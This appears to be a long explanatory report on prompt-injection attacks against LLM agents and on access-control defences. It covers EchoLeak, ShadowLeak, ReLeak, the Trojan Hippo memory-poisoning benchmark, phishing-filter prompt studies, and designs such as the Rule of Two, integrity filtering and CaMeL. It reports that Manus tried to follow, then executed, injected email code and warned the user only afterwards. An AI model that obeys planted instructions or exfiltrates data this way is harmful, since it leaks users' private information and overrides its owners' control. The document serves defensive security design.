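*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024, that let a phishing email make the assistant collect sensitive information from the inbox and put it in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak showed that such an attack could work without a click. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

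An email containing a prompt injection got past a classifier for such injections, a filter for outside links and the browser's list of approved domains. Ravia notes that the email's instructions could be read as addressed to its human recipient, which makes such messages hard for a classifier to detect. The list of approved domains failed because one of the approved Microsoft services could forward data to other addresses. An owner who restricts an agent's network access also has to check what each permitted service can forward.

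Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported that it knew of no attacks on customers that used it. Ravia says that, as far as the researchers know, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, so customers depended on Microsoft for the fix.

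Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and telling the model to treat it as having no authority. The research on role tags described earlier gives little reason to rely on such marks alone. Reddy and Gujral's proposal to base access on where content came from is stronger, because ordinary software can apply it. Ravia similarly argues that an email from outside an organisation should not be able to draw on the organisation's internal data.

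### Later attacks on email agents

ShadowLeak was a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the attacker used a crafted email to instruct the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to the attacker by visiting a web address. The request came from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers could have missed it. An owner who uses a hosted agent needs the provider's logs as well as their own.

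In 2026, Salt Labs tested the Gmail connection of Manus, an agent that can also run code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus at first identified a hidden instruction as malicious and told the user. But the researchers found that Manus had tried to follow the instruction until a security mechanism stopped it. When they disguised the instruction differently, Manus ran the code in the email on its server and warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test, so the result does not show what an attacker could have stolen. The flaw has since been fixed. The late warning shows why an unattended agent needs a control that blocks harmful code before it runs.

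More zero-click attacks on Copilot followed EchoLeak. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on three similar methods of stealing data, together named ReLeak. Owners therefore should not assume that fixing one such flaw protects the product against the next.

### How the system prompt changes an agent's judgement

An attacker can also mislead an email agent with an ordinary phishing message that contains no instructions for a model. Litvak tested how much the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its owner, affects its response to such messages. The study used 1,000 phishing emails with real malicious links and 1,000 legitimate emails, all with text written by an AI model. Eleven models judged every email under each of ten system prompts, making 220,000 decisions about whether to open or block a link.

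The prompt greatly affected how well the models filtered email. With a prompt that put security first, they let through an average of 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones. With a prompt describing an efficient executive assistant, they let through 55% of phishing emails and still blocked 26% of legitimate ones. The share of phishing emails that GPT-4o-mini let through ranged from under 1% to 97%, depending on the prompt.

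Litvak then wrote prompts with a more specific rule that told the model to rely mainly on whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones. But on 73 phishing emails where the attacker used the same domain for both, its detection rate fell to 30.1%. Across all models, the average detection rate on these emails was 43.1% with the rule and 81.2% with a minimal prompt that did not mention domains.

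The models were mostly following the prompt. In 98% of 281 longer explanations for letting these emails through, they cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was legitimate. Sender authentication would not have exposed an attacker who owned the domain, because the owner of a domain can publish valid records for it.

The rule also looked better in the test than it would in many real inboxes, because 98.4% of the legitimate emails had matching domains. Colleagues often send links to other companies' file-sharing or meeting services. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails with links to other domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72.

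Another prompt allowed the model to block an email with matching domains if something else looked suspicious. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the 73 difficult emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail, which would make it useless in most inboxes. In a final check, three models were each given ten emails that Litvak had chosen because they had already fooled all three, and each model let through seven to nine. Because the emails were selected this way, the results do not show how often such attacks succeed in general.

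The study used mostly small, fast models and left out the results of SPF and DKIM checks. Half of its emails were phishing, far more than in a normal inbox. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a particular deployment will perform, but the differences between prompts are too large to ignore. An owner who changes either the model or the system prompt should retest the two together. Denying the agent the ability to open links from strangers is safer still, because a wrong judgement then does no harm.

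### Trojan Hippo and delayed attacks

Litvak's test ends when the model decides what to do with a message, but some attacks take effect much later. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a single email plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, with no visible effect at the time. When the user later discusses money, health, tax, a legal problem or their identity documents, the agent follows the instruction and emails those details to the attacker.

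Das and colleagues tested this on a simulated email assistant with four types of memory. One kept a written list of facts about the user, another used a model to extract facts from conversations, a third searched stored pieces of old conversations, and the last kept as much of the conversation history as would fit. The attacker could send email but could not write to the memory directly, change the user's requests or send mail in the user's name. A program improved each attack email in up to 40 rounds, and the researchers then tested the best version on new cases.

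After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory. For GPT-5-mini, the range was 15% to 85%. Without long-term memory, the rates were 5% and 0%, so the attack depended on that memory. Emails written for GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in up to 70% of tests.

These rates are for an attacker who knows the agent's system prompt, tools and type of memory. The results also varied with the order of the harmless sessions. In 20 repeated trials with the conversation-history memory, the attack had a 100% success rate in 14 and much lower rates in the other six. Still, the attacker in these tests needed the agent to read only one email.

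A check made only when the email arrives can miss this attack because the agent just saves a note at that point and sends private data later. By then, the original email is no longer in the conversation, and many systems load the note into the system prompt, whose instructions models tend to follow. A filter that inspects only incoming email or tool output will not examine the note again. In EchoLeak, the email also sat in the mailbox until someone asked Copilot a question. In chat, a false entry in shared memory can likewise have no effect until someone asks a question.

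Das and colleagues tested four defences that act when the agent saves a memory, retrieves one or tries to send data out. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions, across the types of memory each defence applied to.

| Defence | Attack success | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% to 100% | Nothing |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% to 10% | The agent forgets many of its own earlier suggestions |
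| Save nothing once a session has read the inbox | 0% to 5% | The agent forgets useful facts from email |
| Limit each saved entry to 80 characters | 20% to 85% | Longer entries lose part of their meaning |
| Block sending once a session has read the inbox or a memory derived from it | 0% | The agent cannot read mail and then reply in the same session |

The last defence can be proved to stop the attack. Once the agent reads the inbox, the software marks the session as tainted, meaning that untrusted text may have influenced it. Anything saved during that session carries the same mark, and retrieving a marked memory in a later session taints that session too. No tainted session may send anything. For the attack to succeed, the later session would have to retrieve the planted memory and then send an email. But retrieving the memory taints the session, so the software blocks the email.

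The proof depends on the software keeping the marks on every copy of the text, so it does not cover an agent that saves the attacker's text without a mark. It also covers only sending, so a planted memory could still cause a wrong answer. The rule is practical for an agent that sorts or summarises mail, but a support agent needs a different arrangement because its job is to read messages and reply to them.

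### A support inbox

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer its support email. The simplest design gives one agent the inbox, the whole customer database and permission to send mail. A stranger who misdirects that agent could obtain other customers' records. Starting a new session for each email would keep the conversations apart, but OpenClaw warns that this does not remove the agent's tool permissions. Each session could still search the whole database.

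The shop can instead divide the work into runs with different rights.

| Run | What it reads | What it can reach | Where its output can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | One incoming message | No customer records or saved memory | A record with fixed fields, such as the topic and order number |
| Replying | The message and one confirmed customer's order | That order and the public help pages | The email address on file for that customer |
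| Searching across customers | A staff member's request and fields that software has checked | The customer records needed for the task | Staff only |
| Writing to a new address | A staff member's request, without the stranger's message | The details approved for that recipient | The address that the staff member approved |

The sorting run is a restricted reading agent, which can misread a message but has access to little that an attacker could steal. Ordinary software then checks the fields the agent returns. An order number, for example, is unverified until the software finds the order and confirms that it belongs to an account with the sender's authenticated address. A free-text summary could carry an attacker's instructions into the next run, so the software should either leave it out or treat it as untrusted text from the sender.

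The replying run reads untrusted text and then sends mail, which the strict rule from Trojan Hippo Bench would forbid. The shop can accept this because the software fixes the recipient and the run has no other customer's data. If an attacker misdirects the run, the customer may receive a wrong answer or details of their own order, but the run can't send those details to anyone else. The software should also remove copied recipients, outside images and links to other websites from the reply. The run should not receive staff notes unless the customer is allowed to see them.

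If someone writes from an unfamiliar free account and claims to be a customer, the email may pass the authentication check, but the address will not match the one on file. The agent can then answer from the public help pages. To discuss the order, the shop can contact the customer at the known address. A thief who controls the customer's real mailbox will pass even that check, so changing a delivery address or sending a refund to a new account should require proof that the mailbox alone cannot provide.

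Memory needs the same separation. A note that an agent saves while handling one ticket should stay with that ticket and be labeled as possibly influenced by a stranger. If the shop later asks an agent to look for patterns in all customers' complaints, that run should not load the note as an instruction. If a weekly report has to quote many customers' messages, a run that cannot send email or load outside content can post it to a staff page.

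## Setting access by the least trusted party

An owner can safely let outsiders reach an agent if none of them can use it to do or learn anything the owner would refuse them directly. The owner therefore needs separate limits on what a run may do and what it may reveal.

### The action limit and the disclosure limit

The action limit allows a run only those rights that the agent holds and that the owner would also grant to every invoker and author:

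**R = A ∩ G(p₁) ∩ G(p₂) ∩ … ∩ G(pₙ)**

R is the set of rights the run may use, and A is the set the agent's own accounts hold. The parties p₁ to pₙ are the people and programs that start the run or write text it reads, and G(p) is the set of rights the owner would give p directly. The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so a right stays in R only if A and every G(p) contain it.

The disclosure limit concerns the readers:

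**K ⊆ V(r₁) ∩ V(r₂) ∩ … ∩ V(rₘ)**

The agent may post only what every reader is allowed to see. The readers, r₁ to rₘ, are everyone who can see the agent's output, including people who join later and scroll back. If K is the information in the output and V(r) is what reader r is allowed to see, then K ⊆ V(r) must hold for every reader, where ⊆ means "is contained in".

The action limit must be the intersection of all parties' rights because a run may have no single least trusted party. Suppose a contractor can work on private code but can't query the customer database, and an accountant can query the database but can't see the code. A run that includes both can use neither the code nor the database, so it has fewer rights than either person alone.

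The owner has to decide G(p) in advance and keep it where the model cannot change it. Mellafe Zuvic explains that if a model writes its own list of permitted values, an injection that corrupts the action can corrupt the list too. For an anonymous author, such as the writer of a web page, G(p) is whatever the owner would let anyone on the internet do.

K is hard to measure because a model blends everything it reads, and software cannot tell which documents shaped a reply. A cautious owner therefore counts everything the run has read. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's actions before releasing them. It accounts for everything the run has read by giving each piece of data two labels, one for sensitivity and one for trust. A result is sensitive if any of its inputs is sensitive, and untrusted if any is untrusted.

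An agent needs both limits. A stranger's issue could make an agent push damaging code without revealing a secret, much as Tymshare's customer destroyed the billing records without reading them. Only the action limit prevents that. An engineer who is entitled to customer records might also ask for them in a channel that a contractor is reading. If the contractor has written nothing, the run uses only the engineer's rights, so only the disclosure limit keeps the records from the contractor.

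*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) also separates the two problems in its formal model of an agent with many users. The agent may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting one, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. The constraint on requests is weaker than the action limit, because it applies only when someone more senior has made a conflicting request.

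### Biba's low-water mark

The action limit adapts an idea that Biba published in 1977. He wanted to keep untrustworthy programs from corrupting important data on military computers, so he gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, a rank for how far others may rely on it. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads less trusted data falls to the level of that data:

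**new level = min(program's current level, level of the data it reads)**

The program may then change only data at or below its new level. Its level can fall as it works but cannot rise.

Biba proved that this protection holds along a chain of programs. If one program reads a file and writes another, which a second program then reads, the information can never end up at a higher level than it started. The same reasoning applies when an agent saves a stranger's words for a later run, as long as the saved note keeps the stranger's level. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, a memory likewise takes the lowest authority of anything that went into it, and only the owner can raise that authority.

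Other researchers have applied the policy to the model itself. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a model's effective integrity drops when it reads untrusted data, after which it may not authorise a high-integrity action. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the model's privilege falls to that of the data's source, which is nearly the principle that Willison and Bista discussed on X.

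Biba's levels also allowed for cases like the contractor and the accountant. Each level combined a rank with a set of subject areas, so two levels could differ without either being higher. The minimum of two such levels was the highest level below both. If an owner uses sets of rights as levels, the minimum of two sets is their intersection.

He described two alternatives to the low-water mark, and today's agents include versions of both. His strict policy stops a program from reading less trusted data. GitHub does this when it hides from its Copilot agent any comments by people without write access. His ring policy lets a program read anything and keep its trust level, but the program must check what it reads. An agent that keeps all its rights while reading strangers' issues follows the ring policy, and it relies on a language model for the checking, which the model cannot do reliably.

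Biba's model protects data only from improper changes, whereas the action limit also removes rights to read. Removing the right to read private data protects it even if the disclosure limit fails to cover a route by which information can leave. In practice, owners miss some of these routes. In EchoLeak, for example, data left through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

### One agent with five rights

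In this example, a software company's agent has five rights. The table lists which of them the company would grant directly to an engineer, a contractor and a stranger.

| Right | Engineer | Contractor | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the private repository | Yes | Yes | No |
| Query the customer database | Yes | No | No |
| Post comments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
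| Push branches | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent works in a channel with twelve engineers and one contractor. The company counts them all as parties because any of them can write something the agent reads. The contractor is the least trusted, so the agent loses access to the database and keeps its other four access rights. If the contractor left the channel, the agent could have all five.

When a stranger starts the agent by opening a public issue, the agent keeps only the rights to read the public repository and post comments. The company might still want software to check those comments, because they appear under the project's name and readers may trust them more than a stranger's.

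Suppose an engineer in the channel asks the agent to fix the stranger's issue. The run starts with four rights and loses two when the agent opens the issue. The engineer's authority does not prevent this, because the agent is now reading text the stranger wrote.

If the agent read the private repository before it opened the issue, the private code is still in the model's input. The action limit now stops the agent from reading more private code, but it still allows public comments, because a stranger is allowed to comment too. Only the disclosure limit prevents the agent from quoting the private code in a comment. In GitLost, a public issue led an agent to publish a private file, which broke both limits.

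Starting a new session restores the four rights, as long as nothing from the stranger's text carries over. Restarting is easier for an agent than it was for the programs Biba had in mind, but the new session loses the rights again if it reads the issue.

### Whose permissions should the agent use?

Product designers disagree about what should determine an agent's permissions in a shared space. Some base them on the channel, some on the person asking, and some on both.

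Anthropic argues for setting an agent's access by channel. Its June 2026 post on Claude Tag replaces the question of what a user may do with "what can this agent do in this compartment?" An administrator sets up the access once, the agent can work while nobody is logged in, and revoking the agent's identity ends its access everywhere. Tenable adds that this also restricts users with wide personal access. They can't bring that access into the channel, so the agent writes only in places that an administrator has chosen.

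In the example, the company would satisfy the action limit for the channel's members by using Anthropic's option to match the agent's access to that of the least-privileged member. The company would have to recheck the agent's access whenever someone joined. In a public channel, the least-privileged member is in effect anyone who could join. The option also doesn't cover outside authors, so the agent would keep all four rights after reading the stranger's issue.

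Anthropic's advice on how much access to grant is less consistent. The post praises generous access that owners reduce later, but also recommends starting with a baseline in a few channels, reading the audit trail, and adding access "one deliberate grant at a time". An owner whose channels include guests or contractors has good reason to prefer the second approach, because reducing access later does not recover data that someone has already seen.

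Other products use the permissions of the person who asks. Tenable notes that Slack's own GitHub integration uses each person's GitHub login and shows only what that person can see. It recommends this arrangement wherever the job allows it. In the example, the contractor could not get customer records through the agent, because the database would refuse the contractor's login. But an engineer who asked for a harmless summary would give the agent all of their access, including access to the database.

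The software company Red Hat calls this impersonation and warns that anyone who compromises the agent gains everything the user's login allows. It proposes combining the user's permissions with the agent's:

**effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions**

In Red Hat's demonstration, a user named Bob may read finance and administration documents, and an agent may read finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, it can read only the protected documents that both may see, which are the finance ones. Of the five documents, one of which is a public summary, Bob can open three himself but only two through the agent. Even an agent with access to every department cannot show him the personnel guidelines, which he may not read himself. If one agent passes the work to another, the system allows only the access that every party in the chain has, so a handover can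 never expand access.

Red Hat's formula gives the action limit for a run in which the invoker wrote everything the agent reads, but it does not count other authors. If an outsider planted text in Bob's finance report, the agent would keep its finance access after reading it. Red Hat's system also refuses any request without a user behind it, which rules out scheduled work and automatic responses to events. The action limit allows both, but the owner has to count whoever created the schedule or caused the event.

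OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns against relying on credentials alone. It argues that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions someone has authorised, so security teams must verify whom the agent is acting for.

### What Anthropic has added since June

The optional user-level checks that Anthropic announced in June would be close to Red Hat's intersection. Tenable reported in July that a company could also rely on user identity alone in a particular channel. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted that the checks had not yet shipped and advised companies to "provision as if the overlay does not exist".

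Anthropic's current documentation still describes no such check. Anthropic states that Claude can read and summarise a document for a requester whose own account cannot open it, if a connector that an administrator attached to the channel can.

Anthropic has instead added personal connectors to channels, the option described earlier that lets Claude use a requester's own tools. *Claude Tag*, a page of personal notes on the product, dates the announcement to 24 September 2026. In the announcement's example, an engineer called Priya asks Claude to compare her plan with what her team has shipped. Claude reads the code changes through the channel's GitHub connection and the plan through Priya's own Google Drive. Her task can therefore use the union of the channel's access and her own, rather than their intersection.

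Personal connectors reduce the need to give a channel broad access. If only a few members use a service, they can each connect their own account, and the administrator doesn't have to attach the service to the channel. But scheduled jobs still run on the channel's access, so any tool they need has to stay attached to the channel.

They also make the disclosure limit harder to keep. Everyone in the channel can read what Claude posts, including people who could not open the source. The requester can choose to review every result before Claude posts it, and on the Enterprise plan an administrator can require this. Otherwise, Claude holds back only results that an automatic check flags as sensitive. Anthropic says this check is no guarantee and does not consider whether other people in the channel have the same access as the requester. Priya therefore has to know who is in the channel and what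 each of them may see.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October that year, limits combinations of abilities instead of comparing people's rights. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
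- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the owner must have another reliable way to validate them. Meta based the rule on Willison's lethal trifecta and a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Meta's rule includes changes as well as communication, so it covers attacks like the one on Tymshare, which the trifecta does not.

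Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user by sending a spam message. The owner could block the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from private data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The Rule of Two is much easier to apply than the action limit because the owner doesn't need to know what each person may access. However, the two methods sometimes lead to different decisions.

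| Case | Agents Rule of Two | Action and disclosure limits |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a stranger's issue and private code, then reports only to maintainers and can change nothing | Allows it | Remove access to the private code |
| An agent reads a stranger's issue and pushes branches to a public repository | Allows it if the owner does not count the repository as a sensitive system | Remove the right to push |
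| A contractor asks an internal agent for customer records | Allows it if the owner treats the contractor's messages as trustworthy | Remove access to the records |
| A customer whose identity software has confirmed asks an agent to cancel their own order | Requires approval, because the agent has all three properties | Allow it, because the shop would let the customer do this directly |

For the agent that reports only to maintainers, Meta's answer is probably better. The stranger may cause a wrong report, but the private code can't leak. Removing access to the code protects against an outlet that the owner has missed, but an owner who is confident that every outlet is closed could reasonably keep the access.

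The action limit handles the contractor case better. The Rule of Two protects against text from untrustworthy sources, but here a trusted colleague openly asks for something they should not have. Meta describes its rule as supplementing, not replacing, least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires.

The action limit also lets the shop handle the customer's request automatically, whereas the Rule of Two would require a person to approve each cancellation. This is safe only if the agent can cancel just that customer's order. If it could cancel any order, the message could lead it to cancel other people's.

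The two rules also differ on whether an agent can gain internal access during a session. Meta allows an agent to start with internet access and later switch to internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate outside. Under the action limit, an agent that has read the internet has only the permissions a stranger would have, so it cannot make that switch. Meta's switch prevents data theft, but if the agent can still change the internal systems, text from a web page could lead it to damage them. The owner should therefore make internal access read-only after the switch.

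### Does the limit make the agent useless?

The main objection to the action limit is that an agent with the lowest common access can do very little. Biba saw this problem in his own policy, where a program could lose the right to change the data it was supposed to work on, and the only remedy was to restart it.

The same problem affects agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) observes that a screen mixes trusted and untrusted content, and that treating all of it as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. In the data injection study described earlier, strictly tracking where data came from also kept the agent from finishing most of its ordinary tasks.

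How much this limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the agent's work. An agent that summarises its own team's tickets every week may never read outside text, in which case strangers don't lower its access. The limit reduces usefulness most when a stranger's text has to guide an action that the stranger could not take, as when an agent fixes a bug that a member of the public has reported.

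Defining rights more precisely can restore some of the abilities the agent loses. The company would not let a stranger push branches to its repository, but on GitHub a stranger can usually copy a public repository, change the copy and open a pull request. The agent can have the same right without breaking the action limit. It can write the fix in a copy, using an account without write access to the original, and a maintainer can review the pull request as they would any outsider's. The agent still does most of the work, although it cannot consult the private repository.

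Better models would weaken the case for only part of the limit. In a set of tests that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, planted text asked for an unauthorised action as though the user's task required it. Fifteen leading models attempted the action in 18.9% of cases on average, and twelve cheaper ones in 60.3%, although one leading model never did. If no model ever attempted such an action, even against attackers who adapt, an owner could ignore people who can only plant text when setting access. The owner would still have to consider the contractor, who can invoke the agent, because a model that ignores every planted instruction can still carry out the contractor's direct request for customer records.

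If the agent still needs more rights than the limit allows, the company can split the agent, move the work to another channel, check each requester or require approval.

**Splitting the agent** works well when the task needs only a little information from the untrusted text. One run reads the issue with the stranger's two rights and returns fixed fields, such as the affected file and the software version. A second run never sees the issue, so it can use those fields to search the private code and push a fix. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the reading run call tools, under restrictions that tighten once it has read untrusted data.

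Fixed fields may leave out details needed to describe an unusual bug. As with the support inbox, software has to check the fields, and a free-text summary would let the stranger influence the text that the second run reads too. A mistake in the separation can undo the protection. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* warns that leaving a single piece of untrusted text visible to the privileged model breaks the safety guarantee.

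**Moving the work to another channel** helps when the least trusted party is a known member. The company could create a private channel for the twelve engineers, attach the database there, and leave the agent with four rights in the shared channel. This takes little work to set up and needs no new software, but it excludes the contractor from discussion in the new channel, and the company has to maintain two sets of access. It also doesn't keep out strangers' text, which reaches the private channel as soon as an engineer asks about a public issue.

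**Checking each requester** lets everyone stay in one channel. An engineer's request could use the database, but the contractor's could not. The company needs a reliable link between each person's chat account and their rights in every connected system, and it has to decide whose rights apply to scheduled work. The company also has to keep the contractor's messages out of the engineer's run, or the contractor counts as an author of that run and the run loses database access. The agent should send customer records to the engineer privately, since the contractor can read the channel.

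**Requiring approval** lets the agent take an action that the limit would otherwise forbid. The agent prepares the branch, and an engineer approves that exact change before the software pushes it. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agents' memory, treats such a confirmation as an endorsement, a deliberate decision to let untrusted data influence a sensitive action. The user must authorise the exact value involved, such as an account number. *PerMIT* does not tie that approval to one task or purpose, so an owner who adopts the idea should add this restriction. Otherwise, the agent might take an account number that someone approved for one payment and use it for another.

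Approval takes people's time and works only if they understand what they are approving. Meta warns that a user may confirm a request blindly. The data injection attacks on coding agents showed that the request can also contain the attacker's false information. An owner should require approval only for the few actions that justify careful reading, and show the approver the original change instead of the agent's description of it.

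These measures do not make every job safe. An agent that works overnight, takes detailed instructions from strangers and changes important systems cannot wait for approval, and fixed fields would remove the details it needs. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not fit such background work well either. The owner can let the agent prepare changes overnight for someone to review in the morning, or leave the job to people.

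## Enforcing the limit while the agent runs

An owner who has decided what a run may do needs software to enforce that limit, because a misled model will not keep to it. The software can act before the run starts, when the agent fetches text, when the agent calls a tool, and before the agent's changes take effect. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product involved in GitLost, has controls at nearly all of these points, and GitHub documents them in unusual detail.

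### Trigger checks

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a short job that runs before the model and checks the invoker's role, whether the workflow has expired, and whether the comment starts with a command. If a check fails, GitHub skips every later job. By default, only people with write access or a higher role can start a workflow, according to Libre-Chip's *github agentic workflows*, a copy of the product's instruction file. A triage agent has to respond to strangers, so it needs the setting that opens the workflow to everyone.

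Workflows for pull requests ignore forks unless the owner lists the forks to accept, as GitHub's *Triggers* explains. GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let companies with many repositories set in one place which people, roles and apps can trigger workflows and which events they can use. An administrator could ban `pull_request_target`, the trigger behind the Trivy attack, without searching every workflow file. A trial mode shows what a rule would block before the rule takes effect.

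These checks use few resources and don't depend on a model's judgement. They stop strangers from starting a run directly, but someone using a stolen account can still pass them, and a maintainer can still ask the agent to look at a stranger's issue. Someone may also change the text after the check. GitHub can lock an issue to prevent changes while the agent works on it. The lock doesn't work on pull requests, and it can't undo an edit made between the maintainer's decision and the start of the run.

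Limiting how often each person can start the agent protects the budget against one busy account, but not against someone with twenty accounts. GitHub's *Frontmatter*, the reference page for workflow settings, also describes a daily spending cap across all users. An attacker can still use up the day's budget and make the agent unavailable to others, but that is usually better than an unlimited bill.

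### Filtering text by author

GitHub's earlier author filter, lockdown mode, showed an agent only the issues, pull requests and comments of people who could push code to the repository. That suited agents working for maintainers, but a triage agent has to read outsiders' issues, so GitHub listed issue triage among the jobs for which an owner could turn the filter off.

Integrity filtering is more flexible because the owner sets the lowest trust level the agent may read. GitHub assigns each item a level based on its author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has merged it. The table lists the levels from most to least trusted, following GitHub's reference page for the filter.

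| Level | What GitHub places there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by the project's owners, members and collaborators, pull requests that don't come from forks, trusted bots' posts, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including posts by people with no history in the project |

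When the agent asks for a list of open issues, the request goes to a gateway, a separate program between the agent and GitHub. The gateway fetches the issues, and a component that understands GitHub's roles gives each one a level. The gateway then applies the owner's lists of trusted and blocked accounts, removes every issue below the minimum, and passes on the rest. The model never receives the removed issues, so they can't mislead it. The gateway logs each removal with the author and the reason, so the owner can later find out why the agent missed a report.

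In a public repository, the minimum is "approved" unless the owner changes it. Private repositories have no filter by default, and turning one on would do little, because everything in a private repository counts as approved. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a private issue, the complaint gets the same level as the employee's own words.

Maintainers can override the levels. They can list a contractor's account as trusted, which raises its posts to "approved", or block an account, which hides its posts regardless of other rules. They can also choose one label that approves an individual issue and another that lowers an issue to "none". If labels conflict, the lower level applies. An optional feature uses emoji reactions in the same way.

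Labels are riskier than reactions because a reaction counts only if it comes from a sufficiently trusted account, while GitHub's documentation describes no such check on who applied a label. Automations can add labels, as can people with the triage role. If a triage agent could add the approval label, a stranger who misled it could get their own issue passed to a more powerful agent. According to the documentation, approval also applies to the issue, not to a version of its text, so an owner should assume that the author can still edit an approved issue.

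The label that lowers an issue to "none" does not hide the issue from an agent whose minimum is already "none". The owner of such an agent has to block the author instead.

The filter probably does not cover the text of the event that started the run. According to GitHub, a separate job takes the title, description or comment from the event, cleans it and makes it available for the agent's prompt. The cleaning disables HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites and shortens very long text, but does not check who wrote it. The gateway filters only what the agent later requests through its tools. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a public project with agents, says more broadly that the filter removes untrusted authors' content before the run starts, but the technical pages describe no such step for the event's text.

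An owner should therefore assume that this text gets through and that the role check is the only control on its author. If the owner opens the trigger to everyone and leaves the filter at its default, the agent could read a stranger's issue in its prompt even though the gateway would refuse to fetch that issue. That might explain how the text in GitLost reached the agent.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, acknowledges two larger gaps. First, if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments still count as approved. Second, the system tracks which private repository data came from but does not yet use this to block leaks, so an agent that reads only approved text could still copy private code into a public comment.

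Saved memory needs its own filter, because it could carry content from a run that reads strangers' text to one that doesn't. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* keeps each level's memory in a separate branch, and only runs at that level write to it.

The main drawback of filtering is that it hides useful reports along with malicious ones. GitHub's advice for triage is inconsistent. The maintenance guide recommends a minimum of "unapproved" and claims that the agent then sees all incoming content, while the FAQ recommends "none". "None" fits the levels better, because someone who reports a bug but has never contributed usually has no history in the project, so a minimum of "unapproved" would hide the report.

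### Separating reading from acting

When an agent has to use text from strangers, a separate model that cannot do much harm can read it instead. OpenClaw recommends a reader agent, with read-only tools or none, that summarises untrusted content for the main agent. An email with injected instructions may fool the reader agent, but that agent cannot run shell commands.

As with the support inbox, a reader agent's free-text summary can still carry the attacker's instructions, and even an accurate one repeats any false claims in the email. The main agent may also trust the summary more than it would have trusted the email. The owner should treat a summary as if its least trusted source had written it, so the main agent loses the same rights as it would after reading the original. A reader agent makes attacks harder, but it does not justify giving the main agent more access.

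CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, traces the idea to Willison's 2023 proposal for a pair of models. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, the reader, has no tools and extracts particular values from untrusted text when the program calls for them. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and stores the reader's answers in variables, without passing them to the planner.

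Suppose an engineer asks the agent to email a status update to whoever reported a certain bug. The planner writes a program that fetches the report, has the reader extract the reporter's address, looks up the status and sends the email. Nothing in the report can add a step that deletes a file, because the planner finishes writing the program before the program fetches the report.

The bug report could still make the reader return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before calling a tool, the interpreter checks these tags against the owner's policy, which might forbid sending internal information to an address taken from a public bug report.

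Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test suite for agents with tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later results are less favourable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with newer models, including MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but its success on ordinary tasks fell sharply, and some injections got through when the checks were off. Choi and colleagues saw the same trade-off between security and task completion with strict data tracking.

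Two of the attacks that succeeded without policy checks surprised the researchers, because separating the planner from the reader should have stopped them. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that had an option for every tool and chose among them based on the file's contents, so those contents controlled the agent again.

The same preprint reports that a design called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security in benchmark tests, with no loss of ordinary task success. The result so far comes only from this preprint, but it would remove the main objection to data tracking if other researchers confirmed it on real deployments.

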